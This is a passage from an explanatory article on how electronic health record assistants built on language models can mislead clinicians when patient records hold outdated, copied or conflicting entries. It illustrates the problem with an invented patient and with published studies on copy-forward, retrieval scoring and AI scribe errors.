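# Safety risks when language models answer questions from long patient records with conflicting or outdated entries

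## The patient record and the assistants that read it

An electronic health record ("the record") is the digital file of a patient's care. It holds coded data, such as diagnoses and laboratory values, and the notes that clinicians write in ordinary prose. A longitudinal record covers many visits, often over years and from several institutions. Since 2025, some hospitals have connected large language models to these records to create record assistants, which let a doctor type a question about a patient and get an answer drawn from the record.

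Assistants that read patient records are appealing because reading a long chart takes time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that emergency physicians at one Brussels teaching hospital spend about 20 minutes per patient going through documents before a consultation. But long records also contain outdated diagnoses, conflicting medication lists and suspicions that nobody confirmed. An assistant that relies on such an entry can cite it correctly and still give a wrong answer about the patient.

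### What a longitudinal record contains

The problem list is the record's list of diagnoses, each usually with a status of active or resolved. The medication list gives drugs and doses. The allergy list gives substances and the reaction to each, if it was recorded. Orders are instructions to give a drug or draw blood. Administration entries log what a nurse on the ward gave and when. Laboratory results are numbers with units and dates.

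Free-text notes, such as admission notes, progress notes, consultations and discharge letters, contain most of the reasoning. A coded field can list "atrial fibrillation", but usually only a note explains that the doctor merely suspected it. Clinicians now often have to enter the same diagnosis in both the coded fields and the notes. Griot and colleagues point out that this double work leaves documentation incomplete, often in the coded fields, so the two parts of a record can differ even when no entry is wrong.

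Medicines need particular care, because "she is on apixaban" can mean that a doctor prescribed it, that a pharmacy dispensed it, or that the patient takes it. Prescription and dispensing entries do not prove that she takes it, since people stop taking medicines because of side effects or cost, or keep using tablets from an old box. In hospital, administration entries usually show whether the patient took the medicine, but at home the only way to find out is to ask. Medication reconciliation means comparing all the sources on a patient's medicines to establish what the patient should take and does take.

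Hospitals exchange much of this material in a format called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), which breaks the record into small typed units called resources. A diagnosis is a Condition and a laboratory value is an Observation. Medicines have separate types for the request, the dispensing, the administration and the statement of what the patient reportedly takes. A Condition also has one field for whether the problem is active and another for whether anyone has confirmed it, but staff may not fill in these fields and software may not pass them on.

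Stanford's engineers tried two other approaches before adopting FHIR, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). Data in a reporting database was up to a day old, and combining the database with live messages proved too complex to maintain. FHIR gave them near-real-time data in a format that does not depend on the software vendor, but the format is bulky. *LLMonFHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a phone app that lets patients question their own records, mentions datasets of more than 10,000 resources and 800,000 lines.

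### An invented patient

Mrs Doyle is an invented patient, aged 74. In 2019 a doctor suspected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and entered it in her record. Later heart monitoring found none, but nobody removed the diagnosis, and clinicians have copied it from note to note. She used to take warfarin, an anticoagulant (a drug that makes blood clot less readily). A doctor replaced it with apixaban, a newer anticoagulant, but the record still lists warfarin as "active" alongside apixaban. She had a serious reaction to penicillin in 2009. Her kidney function has fallen this year.

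Her clinician asks: "Which anticoagulant should she be on, and at what dose?"

The wording implies that she should be taking an anticoagulant. These drugs prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation but increase the risk of bleeding, so if she never had the condition and has no other reason to take one, the answer may be "neither". The monitoring may also have missed an episode, since atrial fibrillation can come and go. The warfarin entry was true when written but is now outdated. It also conflicts with the apixaban entry, because the switch was supposed to leave her on one drug. What she actually takes is a separate question, and taking both would be dangerous. The dose of apixaban depends partly on kidney function, so last year's kidney result could be misleading.

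The penicillin reaction is unrelated to anticoagulants and is the oldest of these entries, but unless somebody has tested her since, it still matters the next time she needs an antibiotic. Discarding every old entry would therefore be a poor fix.

### Language models, context windows and agents

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to produce new text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Training gives a general model a good deal of medical knowledge but nothing about Mrs Doyle, so any information about her that the answer depends on must be in the prompt, which is the text that the software sends to the model along with the question. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle at once.

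Whole patient records often do not fit in a language model's context window. At Stanford they run to as many as 20 million tokens, according to *ChatEHR*, Shah Lab's page on the hospital's own assistant. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ordinary use only about 35% of queries to that assistant stayed under 120,000 tokens, the length of a long novel.

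Retrieval selects the parts of a record that go to the model for a given question. In the simplest method, the software always sends the same kinds of data. Alternatively, the model can help make the selection. In LLMonFHIR, it receives a catalogue of the available resources, each with a type, a name and a date. It returns the identifiers of those that match the question, and the app fetches them. The model then writes an answer from the fetched resources, so any lab result it failed to request is missing from the answer.

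A tool-using agent repeats this kind of step, using each result to write the next query until it has enough to answer. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo in this way and set it six tasks from the infection control team's work, using the records of eight patients. The model consistently picked the right tools. Tools can also let an agent act as well as read. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, the Stanford physician Jonathan Chen distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to do things, which includes ordering tests and prescribing drugs.

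### Assistants in use in 2026

Stanford's ChatEHR runs inside the hospital's record software, which comes from Epic, the leading American vendor. Shah Lab reports that by July 2026 ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and had run over 150,000 sessions.

The Brussels hospital is Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, the teaching hospital of the University of Louvain. It also uses Epic. Its assistant uses Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model that the hospital runs on its own server so that no patient data leave the building. In its first five months of general service in 2025, 1,028 people used the assistant.

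OpenAI connected its existing chatbot to the patient record. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced an Epic connection for ChatGPT for Healthcare that is available to organisations but not to individual clinicians. The connection is read-only, and OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* tells users to check the source record "and relevant dates" before relying on a response.

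Duke University's health system has an agent, Scout, that attaches a citation to every claim. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months.

Some of the benefit comes from the length of the record. Shah and colleagues quote a pilot user on a lymph node biopsy that pathologists could not classify after almost 70 special stains. ChatEHR found an outside diagnosis of a rare carcinoma, which a specialist review then confirmed. But searching old and outside documents also brings in Mrs Doyle's suspected atrial fibrillation.

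### From the question to the answer

Suppose the clinician puts the anticoagulant question to ChatEHR. The steps, as Shah and colleagues and Stanford HAI describe them, run roughly as follows.

1. The clinician opens a tab in Mrs Doyle's chart and chooses which data sources to load and for what period.
2. The software collects the matching entries, most of them as FHIR resources, and converts them into a form that suits the model. For complicated patients this assembly takes over 95% of the waiting time.
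3. A router counts the tokens and picks a model. If the material exceeds the model's context window, the software splits it into chunks, runs them in parallel and puts the responses back together.
4. The model generates an answer under a set of standing instructions, the system prompt, and the clinician reads it.

Errors can arise before the model generates any text. If the clinician loads only the last two years of the record, the model receives the recent notes with the copied diagnosis but not the 2019 note that recorded it only as a suspicion. Clinicians cannalways choose a longer period. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced Scout's all-time search option with a two-year window. Splitting the record across model calls can also cause errors. Stanford HAI describes separate calls for medications, laboratory results and procedures, but Mrs Doyle's dose depends on both a medication and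 a laboratory result, so the answer depends on how well the final step combines them.

ChatEHR's public system prompt instructs the model to answer solely from the patient's notes, without outside knowledge. That restriction is awkward here because the rule linking kidney function to apixaban dose is outside knowledge unless a note states it. If information is missing, the model is instructed to explain that it is absent or may lie outside the chosen period. The prompt has no instruction for handling entries that conflict.

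The Louvain assistant relies more on fixed rules. Every prompt begins with the current date and the patient's active allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, each with its entry date. Griot and colleagues included the dates so that the model could detect and question outdated information. The software then adds up to 20 clinical documents, totalling at most 50,000 characters. Mrs Doyle's prompt would presumably include both anticoagulants automatically, along with the diagnosis if it is listed among her chronic conditions. The monitoring report that casts doubt on the diagnosis would be included only if the software selected it as one of the 20 documents.

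### Looking up, summarising and recommending

Clinicians ask these systems for quite different things, and an error does not cost the same in each.

An assistant can answer "Is warfarin on her medication list?" by looking it up. The correct answer is yes, and the clinician can check it by opening one screen. This answer is misleading, but the harm is limited as long as the clinician knows that a patient may not be taking every drug on the list.

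A summary is harder to check because a reader cannot see what it leaves out. A reader can trace each phrase of "74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, on warfarin and apixaban" to the record, but can discover that it omits the heart monitoring only by reading the documents the summary was meant to spare them. Summaries can also contain errors that look correct. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task at Duke found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up incorrectly. Yeh and colleagues note that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot this. Duke caught the problem before clinical use and told the model to copy medication information word for word and do no calculations. At Louvain, a physician in the pilot complained that the assistant seemed to confuse preventive with therapeutic anticoagulation,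 which use different doses, and to mix up the timeline.

A recommendation such as "Continue apixaban at the current dose" carries over any errors in the look-up and the summary and adds a medical judgement, and a busy doctor can act on it at once. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of how researchers test these models, makes the general point that new risks appear as a system is allowed to take more actions.

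The hospitals mostly say their assistants stay on the safe side of this line. Stanford Medicine describes ChatEHR as a tool for gathering information that is "not meant for medical advice" (*Clinicians can ‘chat’ with medical records through new AI software, ChatEHR*, 2025), and Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Most use fits that description. Summaries and syntheses made up 40.4% of Scout's tasks. At Louvain, looking up specific information accounted for 36.8% of conversations and summarising for 26.5%.

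Still, the line is not very firm. Griot and colleagues classed 1,643 of the Louvain conversations (11%) as clinical decision support. When Stanford's team chose among three candidate system prompts for ChatEHR, the five questions it tested on each patient's record included diagnostic reasoning and management planning. Mrs Doyle's clinician would probably say that the anticoagulant question was just checking the chart, but the word "should" makes it a request for treatment advice.

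## How outdated, duplicated and contradictory entries arise

Most misleading entries come from routine work. Mrs Doyle's record went wrong without anyone necessarily being careless. One doctor wrote down a reasonable suspicion, others reused the text, and whoever switched her to apixaban left the old prescription open. More recently, software that drafts clinical notes has also introduced errors.

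Researchers have measured some of these causes much better than others. A computer can count repeated words in 100 million notes, but someone has to check a diagnosis against the patient, or at least against test results and orders, to learn whether it is wrong. The largest studies are therefore about repetition, while the evidence about accuracy comes from small samples and imperfect comparisons.

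### Diagnoses that nobody closes

A patient who recovers from pneumonia by May can still have it marked as active on the problem list in November, because someone has to change the status by hand and no particular clinician has that job. *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage*, a study of software that sorts problem lists by body system, links the clutter to the lists having "no one owner". The HITECH Act, an American law of 2009, made an up-to-date list part of the official standard for using electronic records, but Nair, Bekker and colleagues (2026) describe persistent concerns about accuracy, completeness and governance in *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care*.

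Problem lists also omit some conditions. A patient's kidney disease may appear in every note but have no coded entry. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* points out that many automatic warnings use only coded entries. The software may therefore fail to warn a doctor who prescribes a drug that could harm the patient's kidneys.

Few good figures exist on how many diagnoses are wrong. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* provides one indirect measure by comparing records at the University of Florida's health system with claims to Medicare, the American public insurer for older people. It covered an average of about 13,000 people with type 2 diabetes per year between 2013 and 2020. The two sources agreed 99.1% of the time on high blood pressure, 96.3% on heart failure, 77.6% on stroke or mini-stroke, and only 49.7% on heart attack.

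That last figure does not mean that half of the heart attacks in the record are wrong. Claims are bills, with errors of their own, and a patient treated for a heart attack at another hospital could have a claim but no local entry. The pattern is still plausible, because high blood pressure comes up at visit after visit and has many chances to be recorded in both sources, while a heart attack may come up only once.

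### Suspicions that turn into diagnoses

Record software makes it easy for a suspected condition, such as Mrs Doyle's atrial fibrillation, to end up on the problem list as a diagnosis. A doctor who wants heart monitoring may have to pick a diagnosis to justify the order, and "atrial fibrillation" is quicker to find in a menu than "irregular pulse, cause unknown". If nobody fills in the field for whether the diagnosis is confirmed, the record doesn't show that it was only suspected. Sometimes the entry is simply a mistake. *LLMD* (Porter, Pastel and colleagues, 2024) mentions clinicians choosing the wrong option from a drop-down list.

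Free text can at least express doubt, though readers can misjudge it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, give the example of a clinician who writes that a cancer is unlikely to have come back. The clinician never thought it had, but wrote this because the patient keeps asking and the next doctor should know that. A language model may treat the note as evidence that the team is seriously considering a recurrence.

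### Copy-forward

Clinicians often start today's note from yesterday's and edit what has changed. Any sentence they forget to edit gets today's date, so a finding from last Tuesday appears to have been made this morning. In Mrs Doyle's case, the entry was a suspicion from seven years ago.

The largest measurement of duplicate text in patient notes comes from *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022). It covered all 104 million notes on almost 2 million adult patients at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, from 2015 to 2020. A program marked any run of ten words as duplicate if the same run had already appeared in that note or in an earlier note on the same patient. By this measure, 50.1% of all the text was duplicate. Of the duplicate text, 54.1% matched the note writer's own earlier writing,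 and the rest matched somebody else's.

The method misses paraphrases, so it probably understates repetition. It also detects template wording that two authors both used without copying each other.

Steinkamp and colleagues also report that the duplicate share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Some of that rise may not be real. The collection starts in January 2015, so if the program checked no earlier notes, it counted a sentence copied from a 2014 note as new. Penn also changed its inpatient software during the period. A second study, which avoids the first problem, also found an increase. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, compared about a million outpatient notes from Oregon Health & Science University with the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median overlap rose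 from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018.

Duplicate text comes from software imports as well as from pasting. Epic's record software can log where each character of a note came from. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) used that log to analyse 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians on a general medicine service at the University of California, San Francisco. In a typical note, according to a summary by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, clinicians had typed 18% of the text and copied 46%, and the software had imported the remaining 36%. Healthcare Innovation's *Clinicians Copy and Paste About Half of Text in EHR Progress Notes* explains that imported text is pulled in from another part of the record, such as the medication list.

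These proportions vary a lot between settings. In the Oregon outpatient notes from 2018, Rule and colleagues found that 29.4% of the text was typed, 14.7% was copied and 55.9% came from templates. A template can insert normal examination findings that nobody observed. An import can put a mistaken medication list into every new note, and a reader who then checks the list against the note will find that they agree, because the note's version was copied from the list.

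Steinkamp and colleagues think clinicians who keep copying text are behaving sensibly in a badly designed system. The software requires a new document for every visit and from every author, so copying is the main way to keep an important fact where the next reader will see it. A simple ban would leave that fact in an old note, where it is hard to find. But copying can also spread a mistake to so many places that nobody can correct them all, and an assistant may treat the repetition as supporting evidence.

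These figures don't show how often copied text is wrong. A correct family history copied into forty notes does little harm beyond making the record longer. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) checked the accuracy of copied text in 173 progress notes that resident doctors wrote in an Oregon intensive care unit in 2022. A reviewer compared only the copied passages with orders, laboratory results, imaging reports and drug administration entries from the 24 hours before the doctor finished the note, and found 521 errors. At least one error appeared in 149 of the notes (86%).

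Most of these errors were omissions (320), such as a treatment plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. In another 143 cases, the copied text contradicted other evidence. For example, one note included "holding quetiapine" while nurses were still giving the drug. The remaining 58 errors were outdated statements. In one, the doctors planned to stop a heart drug because the patient's oxygen reading had improved, but the reading had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug.

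The 86% figure sounds worse than it is. It includes many omissions, and 86 of the 521 errors concerned a safety checklist. A single reviewer judged the errors, in a unit where patients' conditions can change by the hour. Grattan and colleagues also did not check the typed text, so we don't know whether it was more accurate. The 58 overtaken statements, about one for every three notes, are the outdated entries in the strict sense. They were the only type of error that became more common as the proportion of copied text rose, though the correlation was weak (0.22).

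### Medicines changed in one place only

Mrs Doyle's record probably lists both warfarin and apixaban because a clinician wrote "stop warfarin, start apixaban" in a note and prescribed the apixaban, but never ended the warfarin entry. The pharmacy may still have a valid prescription for warfarin.

In the quetiapine case, by contrast, the note was wrong and the coded entries were correct. An assistant therefore can't solve the problem by always trusting either the notes or the list.

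It is hard to measure how often clinic notes and coded medication histories disagree. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 mentions of medicines in clinic notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville with the same patients' coded medication histories. Only 16.71% of mentions had an exact match at the same visit. The figure rose to 90.22% when the study also accepted the same ingredient or broad class of drug, within 30 days before or after the note. About 4% of mentions had no related entry at any date.

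Neither 16.71% nor 90.22% measures how often the medication list is wrong. In the lower figure, differences in timing and naming count as disagreements. In an earlier check of 100 mentions that a strict comparison had failed to match, 80 were missed because the software could not translate the drug's name into a standard one, and only 7 looked like medicines that appeared in the note alone.

The high figure relies on too loose a definition of a match. Warfarin and apixaban are both anticoagulants, so a note about apixaban would probably count as matching a list that contained only warfarin. That is the discrepancy that matters for Mrs Doyle. The use of a language model to pick out the mentions also weakens the data. In a random audit of 1,000 mentions, only 582 counted as valid ones that an auditor could assess.

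Sometimes information in the notes is missing from the coded record. Many tests of medical AI use MIMIC, a family of public hospital datasets from Boston with the patients' identities removed. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules and language models to turn 300,720 MIMIC discharge summaries into tables. The summaries listed the medicines patients took before admission for more than twice as many admissions as MIMIC's own tables did. They also supplied ten times as many entries about past history, though that comparison was with billing codes, which were never meant to hold a full history. An assistant that read only the coded tables would miss much of what the doctors knew when they discharged the patient.

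### Records merged from elsewhere

When a patient changes hospital, her old entries may carry over to the new record. That record can then list apixaban twice, at different doses, because the two hospitals entered it at different times. The patient takes one of those doses, or perhaps a third that her family doctor has since prescribed.

Porter and colleagues at PicnicHealth, a company that collects medical records on patients' behalf, report that the company's patients have records from 10 facilities on average, and some from as many as 140. Facilities use different coding standards, and the standards change over the years. A medication list that looks like a single authoritative source may combine what a clinician entered with what the patient remembered.

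In the same preprint, the company claims that 30% of the haemophilia patients in its dataset had contradictory diagnoses of their subtype. Haemophilia is a bleeding disorder whose two main types need different clotting factors, so a mix-up could be serious. But the paper presents the company's own language model as the remedy. The patients' records also come from many places, and records from ten facilities have more chances to contradict each other than records from one hospital. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for haemophilia patients in general, and even less so for people with other diseases.

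### Allergy labels that nobody re-tests

Mrs Doyle had a serious reaction to penicillin. Another patient may have had a rash as a child, during an infection that could itself have caused the rash. Both records show "allergy: penicillin". If nobody wrote down what happened, an assistant cannot tell the two cases apart.

Many people with a recorded penicillin allergy tolerate the drug when a specialist tests them. Few are tested, because testing takes time and supervision, and on any given day it is easier to choose another antibiotic. That antibiotic may work less well or have worse side effects. Removing the allergy from the record without a test would be reckless, because some of these allergies are real and can be fatal.

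### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe drafts a note from the audio of a consultation. The clinician is supposed to correct and sign the draft, which then becomes part of the record like any other note. If the scribe gets a drug name wrong and the clinician misses the error, the record will list a drug that was never prescribed.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, tested scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. All 20 of the vendors it approved had produced inaccurate notes:

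- Notes from 12 vendors named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Notes from 9 vendors contained inventions, such as "no masses found" or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- Notes from 17 vendors missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

These are counts of vendors, so they don't show how often a scribe makes a mistake in practice. With only two recordings, a single difficult drug name might account for most of the twelve. The results may also overstate the products' accuracy. Vendors generated the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

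Accuracy was also worth only 20 of the 530 available points (about 4%) in the choice of vendors, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, and a vendor could have scored zero on it and still been approved.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the error rate per note. They ran the same 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties. On this test, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error. The errors were concentrated in a few areas, including allergies and medicines. Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

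Clinicians who checked samples of the errors mostly agreed that they were errors. A physician among the study's authors upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 they checked. But the headline rate depends heavily on how strict the checking is. When Fox and colleagues gave the checking models a lenient instruction on a sample of the same material, the share of possible errors that were kept rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The scribes also worked without the patient's record, which a hospital installation might supply. Excluding the kinds of error that a record would have prevented lowers the rate to 24.8%.

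Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found similar mistakes in real National Health Service records, where AI scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

### When one model reads what another wrote

Hospitals that use both scribes and record assistants now have language models writing and reading the same records. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one model reads text that another has written. They took 300 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, which predates AI documentation, and altered the notes in controlled ways. A "reader" model then read all the notes from an admission and wrote the section of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. Since every altered record had a matched version of the same admission, any consistent difference between the two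 summaries should come from the alteration.

In the first experiment, the team lengthened the records by inserting short summaries of the notes so far, written by the model Qwen3.8-27B, at random points. For the summaries to make up a share d of the final record, the team added dW/(1 − d) words to a record of W words, so a share of 50% doubled its length. Because added text of any kind might distract a reader, they also built control records with the same amount of other material in the same places. Some controls contained passages copied from the patient's earlier notes, and others contained template boilerplate. In a further control, Qwen reworded the copied passages without changing their content, to test whether AI phrasing alone did any harm.

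The reworded passages had almost no effect on how closely the reader's summary matched the clinician's. The AI summaries lowered the match slightly in all seven reader models. When they made up a quarter of the record, the match fell by between 0.66 and 1.13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with copied text. When they made up half, a language model acting as judge rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with random copied snippets, which is about half of the variation between runs.

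The summaries also became longer and contained more claims that were not in the clinician's version. Claims that contradicted the clinician's version barely increased, so the extra material may have been mostly true but, in the clinician's view, not worth including.

The second experiment is closer to Mrs Doyle's problem. For each admission, the team chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the record. Qwen reworded one passage from a note to create the control version, then added the diagnosis to that passage as an open possibility, in words such as "suspected" or "not excluded". The two records were otherwise identical. The added diagnoses were either "related", meaning that they often occur alongside the patient's main illness, or "unrelated". The team counted a diagnosis as carried over only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the control's.

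The main reader, Gemma-4-26B, carried over 24.6% of the related diagnoses and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Five other readers carried over 5.8% to 31.2% of related diagnoses and 2.5% to 23.9% of unrelated ones. The two readers whose ordinary summaries were rated most accurate carried over the most, so using a more capable reader may not prevent the problem. All of these were open-weight models that the team could run locally, and the strongest commercial models might behave differently.

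At most 0.6% of the readers' summaries changed the added diagnosis from possible to confirmed. The instructions told the readers to keep any hedge exactly as the notes had it, so repeating "possible pulmonary embolism" was arguably correct, and the error was in the text they received. But the next clinician still reads about a possibility that no doctor ever raised. Liu and colleagues tested only one round of reading and writing, so it is unknown whether the word "possible" would remain after several.

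Standard quality scores almost never reflected the problem. The team compared summaries of the altered and control records on five measures, including similarity to the clinician's version and the judge's ratings of accuracy and coverage. Of the 70 comparisons across all the models and both kinds of diagnosis, two showed a detectable difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance, and both differences were tiny. One stray diagnosis hardly changes the score of a whole summary, even when it matters a lot to the patient.

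A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record, and agreed with the automatic scoring on 22. The clinician judged that only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses were possibilities the record did not support, and that most of the others were reasonable for that patient. So the 24.6% and 16.1% include some diagnoses that a doctor might have raised anyway. The team had chosen the diagnoses from billing codes and usually copied the code's official title word for word, which is not how doctors write. Of the 14 unsupported diagnoses, 7 reached the summary, and the clinician judged that 5 of those 7 would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care.

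## How the record is selected and formatted for the model

To turn a record into a prompt, software selects some entries, may shorten them, and converts coded data into text. Developers usually design these steps to keep whatever is relevant to the question and fits the model's limits. In Mrs Doyle's case, the prompt must also include both the heart monitoring report and the diagnosis it casts doubt on, because the model can't compare them if it receives only one. Each step can keep the diagnosis but lose the report.

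### Choosing by date and type of note

The simplest way to cut down a record is a fixed rule, such as keeping only the last two years or only certain kinds of note. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary tool from Epic that physicians at the University of California, San Diego, tried in 2024. The tool used hospital discharge summaries and notes by emergency and outpatient physicians. The input and summary together could total at most 8,192 tokens.

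Mrs Doyle's monitoring report is a test result, so this rule would exclude it unless a doctor had described it in one of those notes. The outpatient notes with the copied diagnosis would all qualify.

Ten physicians wrote comments on 147 of the tool's summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times, the token limit 27 times, and invented or wrong content only 5 times. One complained that the limit had left room for just two notes. In other cases the missing fact, such as a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, was in a note the model had received. Counts of comments don't measure an error rate, and these probably understate omissions, which are hard to spot in a summary. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and current models accept far more text.

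Even so, a hospital tool may use only a small part of the record. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated another Epic tool, IP Insights, across seven hospitals. The tool's 706 summaries, covering 445 patient encounters, used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

Yesil Science goes too far in calling this cherry-picking. Half of the note text at Penn Medicine was duplicate, so a good summary might need only a small share of the notes, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the tool left out anything important. The tool's inconsistency is more worrying. When it generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so a clinician might see a correction in one version that is missing from the other. An automatic detector also flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements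 as hallucinated, although the final check of that detector against physicians covered only five summaries.

### Searching by similarity

Many systems search the record for passages that match the question instead of selecting them by a fixed rule. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) built such a search for hospital notes.

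1. The software cuts the notes into chunks of 512 tokens.
2. An encoder, which is a model that turns text into a long list of numbers (a vector), processes the question and every chunk. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The software scores each chunk by how closely its vector lines up with the question's.
4. A separate keyword search scores each chunk by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before.
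5. The software merges the two rankings. A chunk earns 1/(k + rank) from each, where k is a constant, and the software adds the two values.
6. A final step compares the question with the best chunks token by token and reorders them. The top few go into the prompt.

The score in step 3 is called cosine similarity:

similarity(Q, d) = E(Q) · E(d) / (‖E(Q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

Q is the question, d is the chunk, and E(Q) and E(d) are their vectors. The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

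The formula has no term for the entry's date, its author or whether it is still true, and neither do the keyword score, the merging or the reordering. A date written in a note may shift the note's vector slightly, but the calculation doesn't treat it as a date. AlMannaa and colleagues use dates to put the selected chunks in chronological order, but only after the software has excluded the other chunks.

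The old warfarin prescription closely matches the question "Which anticoagulant should she be on, and at what dose?" A monitoring report that reads "sinus rhythm throughout" will probably rank low because it shares no important words with the question and covers a different subject. Copied text makes this worse. If thirty notes contain "atrial fibrillation, on apixaban" and the software takes the top five chunks, near-identical copies can fill all five places.

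The cutting in step 1 can also separate an entry from the text that corrects it. If one chunk ends with the heading "Stopped medicines" and the next begins with "warfarin 5 mg daily", the search may return only the second chunk.

### Adding a penalty for age

An obvious repair is to lower the scores of old entries. The software could multiply each similarity score by a factor that halves after a fixed period:

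adjusted score = similarity × 2^(−age / half-life)

With a half-life of two years, an entry keeps half its score after two years and a quarter after four.

Now suppose that Mrs Doyle has a chest infection and her doctor asks whether she can have amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Her 2009 reaction is the most important entry for this question, so we assume it has a similarity of 0.9. Because the entry is 17 years old, its score is 0.9 × 2^(−17/2), or about 0.0025. A month-old note about her feet is irrelevant and has a similarity of only 0.2, but it scores about 0.19 and ranks far above the allergy entry.

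A longer half-life raises the allergy's score but also weakens the penalty on outdated results. With a half-life of eight years, the penicillin reaction scores about 0.21, barely above the foot note, and last year's kidney result keeps 92% of its score even though her kidney function has fallen since.

Some entries also become wrong suddenly. If a doctor renewed Mrs Doyle's warfarin and switched her to apixaban a week later, the warfarin entry would be wrong from the day of the switch. A gradual penalty for age would hardly affect that entry for months.

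The penalty can even favour the mistaken diagnosis over the heart monitoring report. Suppose the monitoring took place six years ago. For the question "Does she have atrial fibrillation?", the report might have a similarity of 0.9, which the two-year half-life cuts to about 0.11. Last week's note with the copied diagnosis keeps nearly all of its score, because the old suspicion was copied into a note with a new date.

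How long an entry stays valid therefore depends on the kind of fact as well as its age. A record of a serious allergy stands until someone tests the allergy, a record of an appendix removal stays valid for life, and a sick patient's kidney result can be out of date within days. Software can account for some of these differences. The Louvain assistant that Griot and colleagues describe adds active allergies to every prompt, so it would include the penicillin reaction automatically, but it would also include the outdated warfarin entry in the same way.

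Writing such rules for everything in a record would be hard, even for people who know the records well. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams on a tool for extracting facts from patients' notes. The clinicians knew which notes to trust for a given fact, but in 12 of 14 tasks they had difficulty getting a language model to reproduce their judgement. These research projects covered thousands of patients, so a rule had to work for all of them, whereas a doctor asking about one patient can correct the assistant if she notices the problem.

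### Summaries, timelines and memory systems

Some systems shorten the record in advance and answer later questions from the shorter version. Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, measured how much is lost this way. They had a language model turn the coded history of each of 385 hospital patients from MIMIC into a dialogue between patient and clinician covering several visits. They then asked four models 6,271 questions, giving each model the history in different forms.

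The retrieval version searched by cosine similarity and returned five whole visits. The timeline was a table of the data from each visit, and the summary was 500 tokens long. The two memory systems, Mem0 and A-Mem, used a language model to extract short facts or notes from the dialogue, then searched them. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers, from the lowest-scoring of the four models to the highest.

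| What the model received | All questions | A lab value on a given date | A past treatment | A trend across visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 63–71 | 78–84 | 87–97 | 26–47 |
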